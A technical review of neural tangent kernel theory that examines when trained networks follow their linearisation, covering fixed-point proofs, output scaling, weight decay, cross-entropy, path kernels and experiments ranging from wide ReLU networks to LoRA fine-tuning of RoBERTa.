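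Gradient descent on one neuron can do far better. A cited theorem covers targets of this form when the fitted model is a single neuron with the same σ, and σ is bounded and strictly increasing, with three bounded derivatives. Once n exceeds a constant times d log d, the training error has a unique minimum, gradient descent converges to it, and the excess test error is at most of order √(d log n/n).

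This theorem does not cover ReLU, which is unbounded, has a kink at zero and is flat for negative inputs. It would therefore be wrong to set the figure of 0.091 directly against the d log d result. A fair comparison needs a σ that meets the conditions, such as σ(z) = 2Φ(z) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Its second moment is 1/3 and its linear part is 1/π, so about 0.015 lies above degree one. The table gives the smallest error that any rotation-invariant kernel can achieve on each target as d grows:

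| Number of examples n | ReLU target (second moment 0.5) | Smooth target (second moment 0.333) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between d and d² | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| Between d² and d³ | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Between d³ and d⁴ | 0.011 | 0.0018 |
| Between d⁴ and d⁵ | 0.0046 | 0.0018 |

On the smooth target, the prediction error of one neuron trained by gradient descent falls below 0.015 once the number of examples n is a large enough multiple of d log d. A generic kernel needs on the order of d³ examples for the same accuracy. The linearised ReLU network without biases never reaches that accuracy, because the target is an odd function.

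The kernel has already learned more than 95% of this target's second moment with its linear part. The claim that it "cannot learn a single neuron" is correct if learning means driving the error to zero, but it exaggerates the failure if an error of a few percent is acceptable. Reducing the error further is difficult because, with d = 100, getting below 0.011 on the ReLU target means learning polynomials of degree four, of which there are about 4.4 million.

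The results also depend heavily on the assumption that inputs are uniform on a sphere. No direction is then more useful than another, so the kernel has to spread its examples over all polynomials of a given degree. Images and text do have such structure, and a kernel may need far fewer examples when most of the variation lies in a few directions. The single-neuron theorem assumes the learner is given the right σ and number of neurons in advance.

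Gradient descent can find w* from d log d examples, so the kernel's difficulty is not due to a lack of information in the data. The linearised network fails to use that information because its features stay fixed at random directions, whereas the single neuron's weights can turn towards w*. A wide network's features can also turn towards w* under other scalings of its output.

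## Proofs about when a trained network follows its linearisation

In real training, the gradient features change as the weights move, so the kernel formulas do not automatically apply. To prove that they do, one has to bound how quickly the gradients change with the weights, then show that the network fits the data before the weights have moved far enough for the change to matter.

### An exact fit near the starting weights

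Let F(b) be the vector of the real network's outputs on the n training inputs at weights θ₀ + b. Let Φ(b) be the matrix of gradients at those weights, so that Φ(0) is the design matrix Φ. Taylor's theorem gives

F(b) = F(0) + Φb + e(b), with e(b) = ∫₀¹ [Φ(tb) − Φ]b dt.

Suppose the gradients change at a rate of at most M, meaning that ‖Φ(b) − Φ‖ ≤ M‖b‖, where the norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. The integrand then has length at most Mt‖b‖², so

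‖e(b)‖ ≤ M‖b‖²/2.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari use a bound of this kind to show that the real network has an exact fit close to the linearised one. Assume that the training gradients are linearly independent. Let s be the smallest singular value of Φ and b₀ = Φ⁺r the ridgeless weight change. An exact fit requires Φb + e(b) = r. If we look for a solution of the form b = Φ⁺(r + δ), where δ is a correction to the n residuals, the equation becomes

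δ = −e(Φ⁺(r + δ)).

So δ must be a fixed point of the map on the right. If ‖δ‖ ≤ s‖b₀‖, then ‖b‖ ≤ 2‖b₀‖, and the remainder is at most 2M‖b₀‖². The map therefore sends the ball of radius s‖b₀‖ into itself whenever

q = 2M‖b₀‖/s ≤ 1.

By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself has a fixed point, so an exact fit exists. It lies within q‖b₀‖ of the linearised solution, which makes the linearisation accurate when q is well below 1. (Misiakiewicz and Montanari drop the factor ½ from the remainder, so their condition amounts to q ≤ ½.)

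The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The earlier example has one ReLU neuron, both weights starting at 1, and a single training example x = 1, y = 3. There, M = 1 while the neuron is active, and s = ‖b₀‖ = √2, so q = 2 and the theorem does not apply. The network still fits the training example exactly at a = w = √3. Each weight changes by 0.73 to reach this fit, compared with 1 in the linearised solution.

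### Why training can stay close

Brouwer's theorem proves that a nearby fit exists, but showing that gradient descent finds it takes a separate argument, usually by bootstrapping. As long as the weights stay in a small ball around θ₀, the tangent kernel matrix stays close to its starting value, and its smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number. The training errors then shrink at least exponentially. Since the speed of the weights is at most a constant times the size of the errors, the total distance they travel is finite. If this distance is less than the radius of the ball, the weights never reach the edge, so the kernel matrix stays close to its starting value throughout training.

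These proofs began with *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), which considers fully connected networks where every layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of incoming neurons and all weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The paper proves that the tangent kernel at initialisation converges to a fixed kernel as the hidden layers widen. It also proves that, under gradient flow, the kernel stays at that limit uniformly over any fixed training time T. The second result requires an activation with bounded first and second derivatives, and a loss whose gradient with respect to the outputs has a bounded integral over the training time. Squared error meets the condition on the loss because it never increases during training. Taking the width to infinity first, and then the training time, gives the ridgeless kernel predictor plus a term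 left over from the initial function.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) adds a convergence rate and covers gradient descent with finite steps. Let μ and μ_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel matrix, with μ > 0. For squared error and a learning rate below 2/(μ + μ_max), the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by at most order 1/√N throughout training, where N is the width of each hidden layer. This holds for any input of length at most 1, with probability close to 1 over the starting weights. The proof assumes distinct training inputs and an activation whose derivative is bounded and has no jumps, which excludes ReLU.

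The training set stays fixed while the width N grows, and the constants depend strongly on the data. One step of the proof requires N ≥ (18C³R₀/μ²)², where R₀ bounds the initial training error and C bounds the size and rate of change of the gradients. If C and R₀ stay the same, halving μ multiplies the required width by 16. Two nearly identical training inputs are enough to make μ very small, so the theorem may require an extremely wide network even for a small dataset.

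### A network whose training has an exact solution

Consider a network with one numerical input and no nonlinearity,

f(x) = α Σᵢ aᵢwᵢx,

where α is a fixed output scale. It is linear in x but quadratic in its weights, so its linearisation can fail. Start every wᵢ at 1, half of the aᵢ at 1 and the other half at −1, so that the starting output is zero. The only training example is x = 1, y = 2.

Under gradient flow, the neurons that started with aᵢ = 1 all grow by a common factor g, while the others shrink by the same factor. Training ends when αN(g² − g⁻²)/2 = 2. At that point the tangent kernel at x = 1 is

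√(1 + q²) times its starting value, with q = 2/(αN),

and this q is the same ratio as in the fixed-point condition. For α = 1/√N, it equals 2/√N. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about 1% and the kernel grows by 0.02%, so the trained network follows its linearisation very closely.

### Penalties on the distance from the start

Kernel ridge regression with λ > 0 corresponds to training with the penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖². In *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, Hu, Li and Yu (2019) study this penalty and a second method, which gives each training example its own extra variable cᵢ, fits yᵢ with f(xᵢ) + √λ cᵢ, and discards the cᵢ after training.

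For a linearised network that starts at zero output, gradient descent produces the same weights with the extra variables as with the penalty. With the extra variables, each step changes cᵢ by √λ times the error on example i, and changes b by the sum over all examples of the error times φ(xᵢ), both multiplied by the same factor. So b always equals Φᵀc/√λ. The extra variables therefore add √λΦᵀc = λb to the gradient, the same term that the penalty adds. If the learning rate is at most 1/(‖K‖ + λ), both methods converge to the kernel ridge predictor.

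This theorem is about the linearised model. Hu and colleagues assume that a sufficiently wide real network follows it, and say that the ResNet-34 image classifier in their experiments probably does not. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* supplies the missing step for smooth activations and gradient flow. Any penalty on the distance from θ₀, however weak, keeps the weights in a ball that does not grow with width. To see why, write the objective as C + (β/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where C ≥ 0 is the loss on the training outputs. Gradient flow never raises the objective, so if C starts at C₀, then

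‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ √(2C₀/β)

at all times. The second derivatives of the network in its weights are at most of order (log N)^c/√N in this ball, for a constant c that depends on the architecture. The Taylor remainder is therefore at most of order C₀(log N)^c/(β√N). A small β keeps the guarantee but makes it much weaker at a given width.

### Why weight decay is different

For a homogeneous network whose output is zero at initialisation, weight decay towards zero and a penalty on the distance from the initial weights give the same predictor in the linearised model. In a real network, they can give completely different predictors after long training.

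The data do not directly affect the part of θ₀ outside the span of the training gradients. Near the start, weight decay shrinks that part roughly like e^(−λt), so by a time of order 1/λ the weights have moved a distance comparable to the length of θ₀. For the product network with α = 1/√N, that length is √(2N), whereas fitting the data requires moving the weights only about √2. The real network's features shrink with the weights, while the linearised features stay fixed.

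With N = 10,000 and λ = 1, the linearised network predicts 4/3 at x = 1, but the real network converges to zero. Since a² + w² ≥ 2|aw|, producing a nonzero output f at x = 1 requires the squared weights to sum to at least 2|f|/α = 200|f|, and the penalty on those weights exceeds any reduction in training error. With λ = 0.001, the real network reaches an output of 1.9, close to the linearised 1.999. Its weights are still far outside the linear region, because half of its neurons have decayed to zero and the weights of the other half have fallen from 1 to about 0.2.

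These calculations help explain the conditions in Lee, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Leverage Score Sampling for Neural Networks*, who prove an equivalence between tangent-kernel ridge regression and a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with weight decay towards zero. They train only the first layer. Up to logarithms, they require:

- a penalty λ of at most order 1/√N;
- a number of iterations of order 1/μ;
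- a width N of at least order n⁴d/(μ⁴ε), where ε is the desired accuracy on the training predictions.

Training thus stops long before weight decay has acted on most of θ₀. The theorem also allows only a tiny penalty. If we ignore constants and logarithms, for 100 examples in 10 dimensions with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it requires 10¹⁵ neurons and a λ of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸. With so small a penalty, ridge regression is almost the same as its ridgeless limit, so the theorem offers little support for treating practical weight decay as a kernel ridge penalty.

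### Cross-entropy

Classification raises another difficulty. Like the logistic loss, cross-entropy without a penalty has no minimiser when the targets are one-hot and the network can fit the labels, so the weights eventually leave any fixed ball around θ₀.

*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* gives two ways to prevent this. With the distance penalty, its theorem covers cross-entropy with any targets, including those that give one class probability 1. Without the penalty, every target must give every class a positive probability. Label smoothing ensures this by moving a little probability from the correct class to the others. With three classes and targets of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss is lowest when the output for the correct class exceeds each of the other two by log 18 ≈ 2.9, a finite gap that the weights can reach without moving far.

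In both cases the network and its linearisation differ by at most order (log N)^c/√N, for all inputs in a bounded region and at all times. Adding the same number to every class output does not change the probabilities, so without a penalty the loss does not determine that number. In that case the theorem applies to the outputs after subtracting their average or fixing one class as a reference, and the predicted probabilities agree either way.

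The proof treats the softmax function, which turns outputs into probabilities, as part of the loss. Earlier work had shown that the tangent kernel changes during training if softmax counts as the network's last layer. The two results are compatible because the outputs before softmax follow a linear model in the weights, and the probabilities are a nonlinear function of those outputs.

### Output scale and the objection to width

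All of these theorems assume a wide network, but *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* attributes a network's kernel-like behaviour to the scale of its output rather than its width. Essentially any parametric model can train lazily if its output is multiplied by an explicit scale factor and starts close to zero.

The fixed-point condition shows this. Multiplying the output by α multiplies M and s by α and divides the required weight change ‖b₀‖ by α, so the ratio q = 2M‖b₀‖/s falls by a factor of α, whatever the number of neurons. In the product network, how lazily training proceeds depends only on αN. Two neurons with α = 100 therefore train as lazily as 40,000 neurons with α = 1/√N, because αN is 200 for both.

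To change the output by an amount of order one, N neurons that all contribute must each change by about 1/(αN). With α = 1/√N this is 1/√N, which vanishes as the network widens. With α = 1/N each neuron has to change by an amount of order one at any width. For the product network, the exact results are:

| Output scale α | Neurons N | Growing weights go from 1 to | Kernel at x = 1 grows by a factor of |
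| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/√N | 100 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 1/√N | 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.0002 |
| 1/N | 100 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| 1/N | 10,000 | 2.06 | 2.24 |

(With α = 1/N the gradients are also smaller, so the step size has to grow with N to keep training at the same speed.)

The product network ends up as f(x) = 2x under either scaling, because it has only one input and no nonlinearity. With several inputs and a nonlinear activation, the 1/N scaling allows the first-layer vectors to turn towards useful directions, which is feature learning. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the limit, known as the mean-field limit. Each neuron is a particle with position (aᵢ, wᵢ), and its velocity depends on the other neurons only through their overall distribution. As N grows, this distribution follows a nonlinear differential equation, and the network does not reduce to a fixed kernel. (Their section 6.3 misprints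 the mean-field scaling as 1/√N.)

When the target is a single neuron, σ(⟨w*, x⟩), symmetry reduces the equation to three quantities per neuron: its output weight, its component along w* and the length of the rest of its weight vector. Misiakiewicz and Montanari report that numerical solutions of the reduced equation learn the target, which would mean that a very wide network can learn it from a number of examples proportional to d. They do not give a full proof. The rotation-invariant kernels discussed earlier cannot drive the error to zero on such a target with any number of examples polynomial in d.

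Lee and colleagues (2019) attribute linearisation to width and not to the particular parametrisation. This conflicts with the scaling objection less than it seems to, because both parametrisations they compare use the usual 1/√N scaling. One puts the factor 1/√N outside the weights and the other puts it in the spread of their starting values. Given suitable learning rates for each layer, the two versions train identically. Width produces laziness under this scaling, but not under the 1/N scaling.

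In *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) train models that approximate a large array of numbers by a sum of products of vectors. Whether such a model reaches a tangent-kernel limit depends jointly on the size of the array, the number of terms in the sum and the variance of the starting weights. If every product must use the same vector in each position, there is no tangent-kernel limit at all.

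### Small movements in many neurons, and depth

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that "lazy" understates how much a wide network changes during training. In their experiments, the change in each hidden neuron's activation vanishes as the network widens, but the length of the vector of all these changes does not. They also prove that the last hidden layer's activations do not stay constant. Jacot and colleagues had similarly noted in 2018 that the lower layers learn through many small changes.

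The product network with α = 1/√N has this property too. Its N activations at x = 1 each change by about 1/√N, so the vector of changes has a length of about 1. But the vector of activations has length √N, so the relative change vanishes as N grows, and so does the change in the kernel. Whether to call this feature learning is partly a matter of definition. It does not count if the term requires a substantial change in the tangent kernel, and the network still has the limits of a fixed kernel.

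As an infinitely wide ReLU network gets deeper, its kernel predictor stops distinguishing between inputs outside the training set. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that the output stays non-trivial on large datasets if the depth and the stopping time grow at suitable rates with the number of examples. They assume fully connected layers, inputs on a sphere, infinitesimal learning steps and widths far greater than the depth. The last condition matters because the tangent kernel of a network whose depth is comparable to its width varies greatly from one random initialisation to the next.

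### What the linear regime is still good for

Misiakiewicz and Montanari accept that linearised networks are much less powerful than fully trained ones, but argue that the linear regime allows proofs of behaviour that seems puzzling in neural networks generally. Extra parameters make it easier for gradient descent to reach zero training error on a non-convex objective. Gradient descent also selects one of the many solutions that fit the training data, and that solution can match noisy labels exactly and still predict well.

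The label-noise bound of Hu and colleagues is a good example of what this buys. For noise of scale τ, it limits the error on clean labels to roughly

(√λ/2)·√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) + O(τ/√λ),

plus terms that vanish as n grows. Here y is the vector of clean labels, even though training only uses the noisy ones. If yᵀK⁻¹y grows slowly enough, letting λ increase slowly with n sends both terms to zero.

I find the reply convincing as a defence of the theory, but it shows only that a non-convex network can be easy to optimise and can interpolate harmlessly, with a mechanism for both. A practical network may have these properties for other reasons, particularly if its features change a lot during training.

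### Kernels accumulated along the training path

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has claimed that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, meaning a weighted sum of kernel values between a new input and the training inputs. This sounds stronger than any of the theorems above. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, restate and prove his theorem. It requires only that the model be twice continuously differentiable in its weights, so the network need not be wide and the weight changes need not be small.

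Let Kₜ be the tangent kernel at the weights reached at time t, and let uᵢ(t) = yᵢ − fₜ(xᵢ) be the current error on example i. For gradient flow on half the squared error, the chain rule gives

dfₜ(x)/dt = Σᵢ uᵢ(t)Kₜ(x, xᵢ),

and integrating up to time T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ uᵢ(t)Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

Domingos defines the path kernel P(x, xᵢ) as the integral of Kₜ(x, xᵢ) over the training time. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by P(x, xᵢ) gives Σᵢ cᵢ(x)P(x, xᵢ), where cᵢ(x) is an average of the error uᵢ(t), weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ). This has the form of a kernel machine, except that the coefficients depend on the new input x. In kernel ridge regression the n coefficients α are the same for every x. Courtois and colleagues find this dependence hard to interpret and prefer to leave the formula as an integral. They point out that the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly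 a kernel machine. For gradient descent with finite steps ηₖ, they prove a similar formula with an error of order Σₖ ηₖ².

The path kernel also depends on the labels, because they affect how the weights change during training. In the product network with α = 1/N, the tangent kernel at x = 1 grows by a factor of 2.24 when the target is 2 and 4.12 when the target is 4, with the same training input. The path kernel therefore cannot be computed before training, and unlike a predictor with a fixed kernel, the trained function need not be linear in the targets.

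Under lazy training Kₜ hardly changes, so K(x, xᵢ) can be taken outside the integral and the coefficients no longer depend on x. The formula then reduces to the earlier gradient-flow predictor for a fixed kernel. Domingos's theorem therefore covers lazy training, but it cannot be used to show that a given network trains lazily.

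## Experiments comparing trained networks with kernel predictors

The theorems on lazy training assume very wide networks, and nobody has useful values for most of their constants. Experiments are therefore the main way to find out whether a network of practical size behaves like a kernel method. The conclusions an experiment can support depend on whether its kernel comes from an infinitely wide network, the gradients at the starting weights, or the gradients after training.

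### What each comparison can test

Comparing a trained network with its infinite-width kernel predictor tests two approximations at once. The gap between their predictions is the difference between the trained network and its linearisation plus the difference between that linearisation and the infinite-width predictor, and these can partly cancel. Comparing the network with the predictor from the empirical kernel at the starting weights leaves only the first difference, because that kernel already includes the effects of finite width. Comparing it with the predictor from the kernel at the trained weights tests neither approximation, because the gradients that define that kernel already depend on the training labels.

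| Kernel | Do the training labels affect it? | What close agreement supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite-width | No | The network is wide enough and stays near its linearisation |
| Empirical, starting weights | No | The network stays near its linearisation |
| Empirical, trained weights | Yes | The trained gradients contain features that suffice for the task |

A gap between the trained network's predictions and the kernel's can have causes other than feature learning. Training may have stopped early, or the experimenter may have used weight decay towards zero for the network and a different penalty for the kernel. The network's random initial output also causes a gap if the kernel formula leaves it out.

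Many experiments report only test errors, which don't determine how closely two predictors agree. If two predictors have root-mean-square errors e₁ and e₂ on the same test inputs, the root-mean-square difference between their predictions is at least |e₁ − e₂| and at most e₁ + e₂. Predictors with unequal errors must therefore make different predictions, but two predictors that both have an error of 0.2 can agree exactly or differ by as much as 0.4.

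Even when a trained network's predictions agree with those of its tangent kernel, the agreement may be weak evidence about that kernel in particular. With few examples, ridge regression on the earlier ReLU tangent features behaved like linear ridge regression. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami et al., 2022) proves that many other kernels also give the same predictions as linear ridge regression, with suitable penalties, if the inputs are linear mixtures of independent variables and n grows in proportion to d. On such data a lazy network would match a Gaussian kernel or a linear model just as well as its own kernel, so a comparison is much more convincing if it includes an unrelated kernel as a control.

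### Networks approaching the infinite-width kernel

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, measured the difference between predictions directly. They trained fully connected networks with 64, 128, 256 and 512 neurons per hidden layer on inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in five dimensions. The target was

y = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂x₃ + 0.04x₄² − 0.04.

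The experiments compared each network with a predictor trained by gradient descent with the infinite-width kernel. Both used the same step size and were compared at the same point in training, so stopping early affects both alike.

Over five runs, the mean squared difference between the predictions of the network and the kernel predictor shrank during training after a short initial phase, and it was smaller for wider networks. Wider networks also stayed closer to their starting weights, and their test errors approached that of the kernel predictor. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the squared difference that scales as 1/N for N neurons per layer and grows as the fourth power of training time. The difference fell with time in the experiment, so the bound is probably very loose for long runs.

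The results appear as curves, and the description of the experiment omits the number of training examples and the depth of the networks, so it is hard to judge how close a network with 512 neurons is to the kernel predictor. The task is also easy for a kernel. On this sphere the term 0.5x₁ has variance 0.05, while the two quadratic terms together have variance of about 0.0026, so 95% of the target's variance is linear and a network has little to gain from learning features.

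In their theory, Zhou and colleagues fix the output weights and pair neurons in the last hidden layer so that the initial output is zero. In a deep network, this pairing makes the gradients of all earlier layers zero at initialisation, as the doubling trick does. If the experiment uses the same initialisation, its kernel includes gradients from only the last hidden layer.

### A wide network that misses its kernel

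A network with 10,000 neurons per hidden layer ought to be closer still. But Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, found that networks of this width predicted much worse than their kernels. In each of 50 trials they generated 1,000 examples with 15 input variables and used two thirds of them for training. They drew the targets from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the infinite-width tangent kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They then trained networks by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002, for 3,000 passes through the data with one hidden layer and 6,000 with two. The average root-mean-square test errors were:

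| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Tangent kernel with biases | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Tangent kernel without biases | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Kernel of the untrained network's outputs | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Laplace kernel, unrelated to networks | 0.104 | – |

The one-layer tangent kernel with biases generated the targets, so the ridgeless predictor with this kernel is the best possible. For any other predictor, the expected squared error is the kernel's squared error plus the mean squared difference between the two predictors. The one-layer network's predictions therefore differ from the kernel's by a root-mean-square of about √(0.207² − 0.063²) ≈ 0.20, roughly three times the kernel's own error.

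The cause is much less clear. Liu and colleagues report no training error, so we cannot tell whether the networks had finished fitting. Their kernel formula also omits the network's output at initialisation, which can leave a gap between the network and the kernel predictor at any width.

The scaling of the inputs may be a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues describe a 15 × 1,000 matrix of inputs and rescale each row to length one. Taken literally, this normalises each variable across the dataset and leaves the individual inputs with a length of about 0.12, whereas the theorem they are testing assumes a length of one. The kernel formula then implies that the targets within a dataset have a standard deviation of only about 0.17. With an error of 0.207, the network would be doing worse than someone who predicted the average training target every time, which suggests that training went badly.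 (The other reading, with every input at length one, does not fit the results. A rough calculation puts the kernel's own error near 0.3 in that case, several times the reported 0.063.)

Liu and colleagues give two more arguments against the equivalence. The first is that adding a layer cut the network's error by 7% but barely changed the error of the kernels with biases, and slightly raised the error of the kernel without biases. This is further evidence of a mismatch but does not help to explain it. The second is that the untrained network's kernel should not be able to match the tangent kernel, because an untrained network has learned nothing from the data. This is wrong, because regression with that kernel does learn from the data. It corresponds to training only the output layer of an infinitely wide network. Two kernels can have similar errors whether or not either describes a fully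 trained network.

So a width of 10,000 does not guarantee that a network trained with an ordinary procedure will agree with the kernel predictor. The experiment is weak evidence against the theorem, and even weaker evidence that feature learning caused the gap.

### Image classifiers and moving kernels

In 2019 Lee and colleagues reported, alongside their theorem on wide networks, that the outputs of finite networks agreed closely with those of their linearised versions across several architectures, optimisers and losses. According to Liu and colleagues, experiments in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* found around the same time that convolutional networks of the kind used for images perform worse as they become lazier. These results are compatible because a suitable setup can keep a network near its linearisation, but staying near it may reduce accuracy.

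Later work has mostly confirmed that linearising a network worsens its performance. Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-induced NTK*, refer to a noticeable performance gap between tangent-kernel regression and deep networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) attributes the weakness of linearised networks to the absence of feature learning, and adds that they often lead to overestimates of how much data a network needs.

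Other experiments track the kernel itself during training. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measure how well it lines up with the vector y of training targets, using

yᵀKy / (‖y‖²‖K‖_F),

where ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The value is 1 if K is a positive multiple of yyᵀ. A high value helps regression, because ridge regression shrinks a target least along the kernel's leading eigenvectors.

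One experiment used a four-layer network trained on about 2,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with squared error and full-batch gradient descent. From the same starting weights, and at roughly the same final training loss, larger learning rates produced kernels with higher alignment. A small vision transformer showed the same pattern. Much of the increase came in bursts. With a large enough learning rate η, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives rises to about 2/η and then oscillates around it. In one case, the alignment rose by 0.029 during six steps in which this eigenvalue fell. Over the next 15 steps, the eigenvalue rose again and the alignment fell by 0.021.

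A theory with a fixed kernel cannot explain this effect, because under squared error every stable learning rate would lead to the same ridgeless predictor. Here the learning rate changes the kernel, so architecture, data and starting weights alone do not determine the trained kernel.

### Kernels taken from trained networks

Jiang and colleagues also analyse a two-layer linear network, which makes it easy to see how labels enter a kernel. Once a small initialisation has grown into a rank-one structure, the outputs on the training set are F = cv, where c is the length of the second-layer weight vector and v is a vector with one entry per example. The tangent kernel matrix is

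c²G + vvᵀ,

where G contains the inner products of the training inputs. When the network fits the targets exactly, v = y/c, and the kernel becomes c²G + yyᵀ/c². The training targets are now part of the kernel matrix.

Nonlinear networks have a similar property if their output is a weighted sum of the last hidden activations, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ(x), as it is in most regression networks. The derivative of f with respect to aᵢ is hᵢ(x), so the trained activations are among the tangent features. Coefficients of aᵢ on these features and zero on the rest reproduce the trained network exactly, so the network lies in the function space of the trained kernel. Ridge regression with this kernel minimises its objective over that space, so its squared error on the training set is at most the network's squared error plus λΣᵢaᵢ².

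This matters for reading Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*. They trained a network to predict the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting, using only the proportions of its chemical elements. Their data came from SuperCon, a database of superconductors, and included 16,414 compounds. They then ran kernel ridge regression on the same temperatures, with the tangent kernel at the trained weights and with the one at the untrained weights:

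| Predictor | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| Regression with trained kernel | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
| Regression with untrained kernel | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

The trained kernel's errors are about 6% larger than the network's on both measures. The root-mean-square errors are more than three times the mean absolute errors, so a minority of compounds with large errors must account for much of the total. The earlier inequality allows the predictions of the network and the trained kernel to differ by anything from 0.4 K to 14.8 K, so the table does not show that they agree on individual compounds.

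Kaplan and colleagues do not state whether these errors are on compounds outside the training set. If they are on training compounds, a close match is almost automatic when λ is small, by the algebra above. A match on new compounds would be more informative, because the regression could use the many other tangent features to fit the training data in a way that generalises badly.

The untrained kernel's poor result is little evidence of how well a good fixed kernel could do. Its mean absolute error was 21.7 K, whereas predicting 0 K for every compound would give an error of 17.5 K, if the third column of the original table is the average transition temperature, as it appears to be. If Kaplan and colleagues used the same λ for both kernels, the one with smaller eigenvalues would also have undergone more shrinkage.

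The trained kernel shows that the learned features are stored in the network's gradients, since a predictor that uses the gradients without the network's output is nearly as accurate. The gradients also contain structure that the labels do not directly supply. Two coordinates account for 92% of the variance in the trained feature space. The superconductor CeCoIn₅ has YbRh₂Si₂ as a near neighbour in this space, although the two share no elements. Both belong to a class of materials in which electrons behave as if they were unusually heavy.

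Building the trained kernel requires first training the network on the labels, and the feature learning happens during that training. The results therefore do not show that a kernel fixed in advance would have learned the task. Kaplan and colleagues also interpret the gap between the two kernels as a sign of feature learning.

Reusing the labels also affects uncertainty estimates. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026), a particle-physics study, treats the network's output and tangent kernel at several stages of training as the mean and covariance of a Gaussian process, then conditions the process on the data. The mean and covariance are independent of the data only at the starting weights. At later stages, conditioning uses the same data a second time, so the error bars can be too narrow.

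### Language models near their pretrained weights

Fine-tuning is an intermediate case between the starting kernel and the trained kernel. It starts from the pretrained weights, so its kernel is fixed before the new labels are used but already reflects what the model learned during pretraining. Fine-tuning could therefore be almost perfectly linear even if pretraining was nothing like kernel regression.

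*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* tests this mainly on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. The model is fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and Yelp reviews. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. One matrix in each pair normally starts at zero. Linearising LoRA drops the product of the two matrices' changes, just as linearising the earlier one-neuron network dropped the product of its two weight changes.

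To measure closeness to linear behaviour, the study compares the fine-tuned model's outputs with those of its linearised counterpart. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predicted probabilities, which is zero when the two agree. The study varies the strength λ of a pull towards the pretrained weights:

| λ | CoLA: KL divergence | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance from pretrained weights | SST-2: KL divergence | SST-2: accuracy |
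| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.106 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 0.320 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.138 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.179 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.210 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 0.540 | 91.6% |

Regularisation brings the models closer. Increasing λ from 0 to 10 lowers the divergence by about a third on CoLA and a fifth on SST-2, with almost no loss of accuracy. The strongest regularisation lowers the divergence further but reduces accuracy on CoLA by five percentage points.

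The remaining differences are not small. The SST-2 values without regularisation are about 0.49, which is the divergence of a model that gives the correct class a probability of 50% from one that gives it 95%. The table gives accuracies only for the fine-tuned model, not the linearised one.

The pull towards the pretrained weights also differs from a ridge penalty, because the training rule applies it to a weight only when moving that weight back would not, to first order, increase the loss. At a ridge solution, moving any changed weight back would increase the loss, so the rule would switch off the penalty on those weights, where ridge regression needs it. The experiments also use cross-entropy and the AdamW optimiser, while the study's theorems assume squared error and gradient descent. The experiments support the idea that staying near the pretrained weights encourages linear behaviour,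 but they do not test the equivalence with kernel ridge regression at a given λ.

The study also proposes predicting how well fine-tuning will work from the kernel's condition number, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small ridge term. It computes this from only 32 training examples. Across datasets, higher condition numbers tend to go with lower accuracy, but there are only four datasets and they differ in many other ways. On Yelp, the condition number ranges from 39 to 4,167 depending on which layers and matrices are trained, while accuracy stays between 88.20% and 88.24%. The study argues that such comparisons are unfair unless the ridge term changes with the choice of parameters. That may be right, but it means the condition number is not yet much use for choosing which parameters to train.

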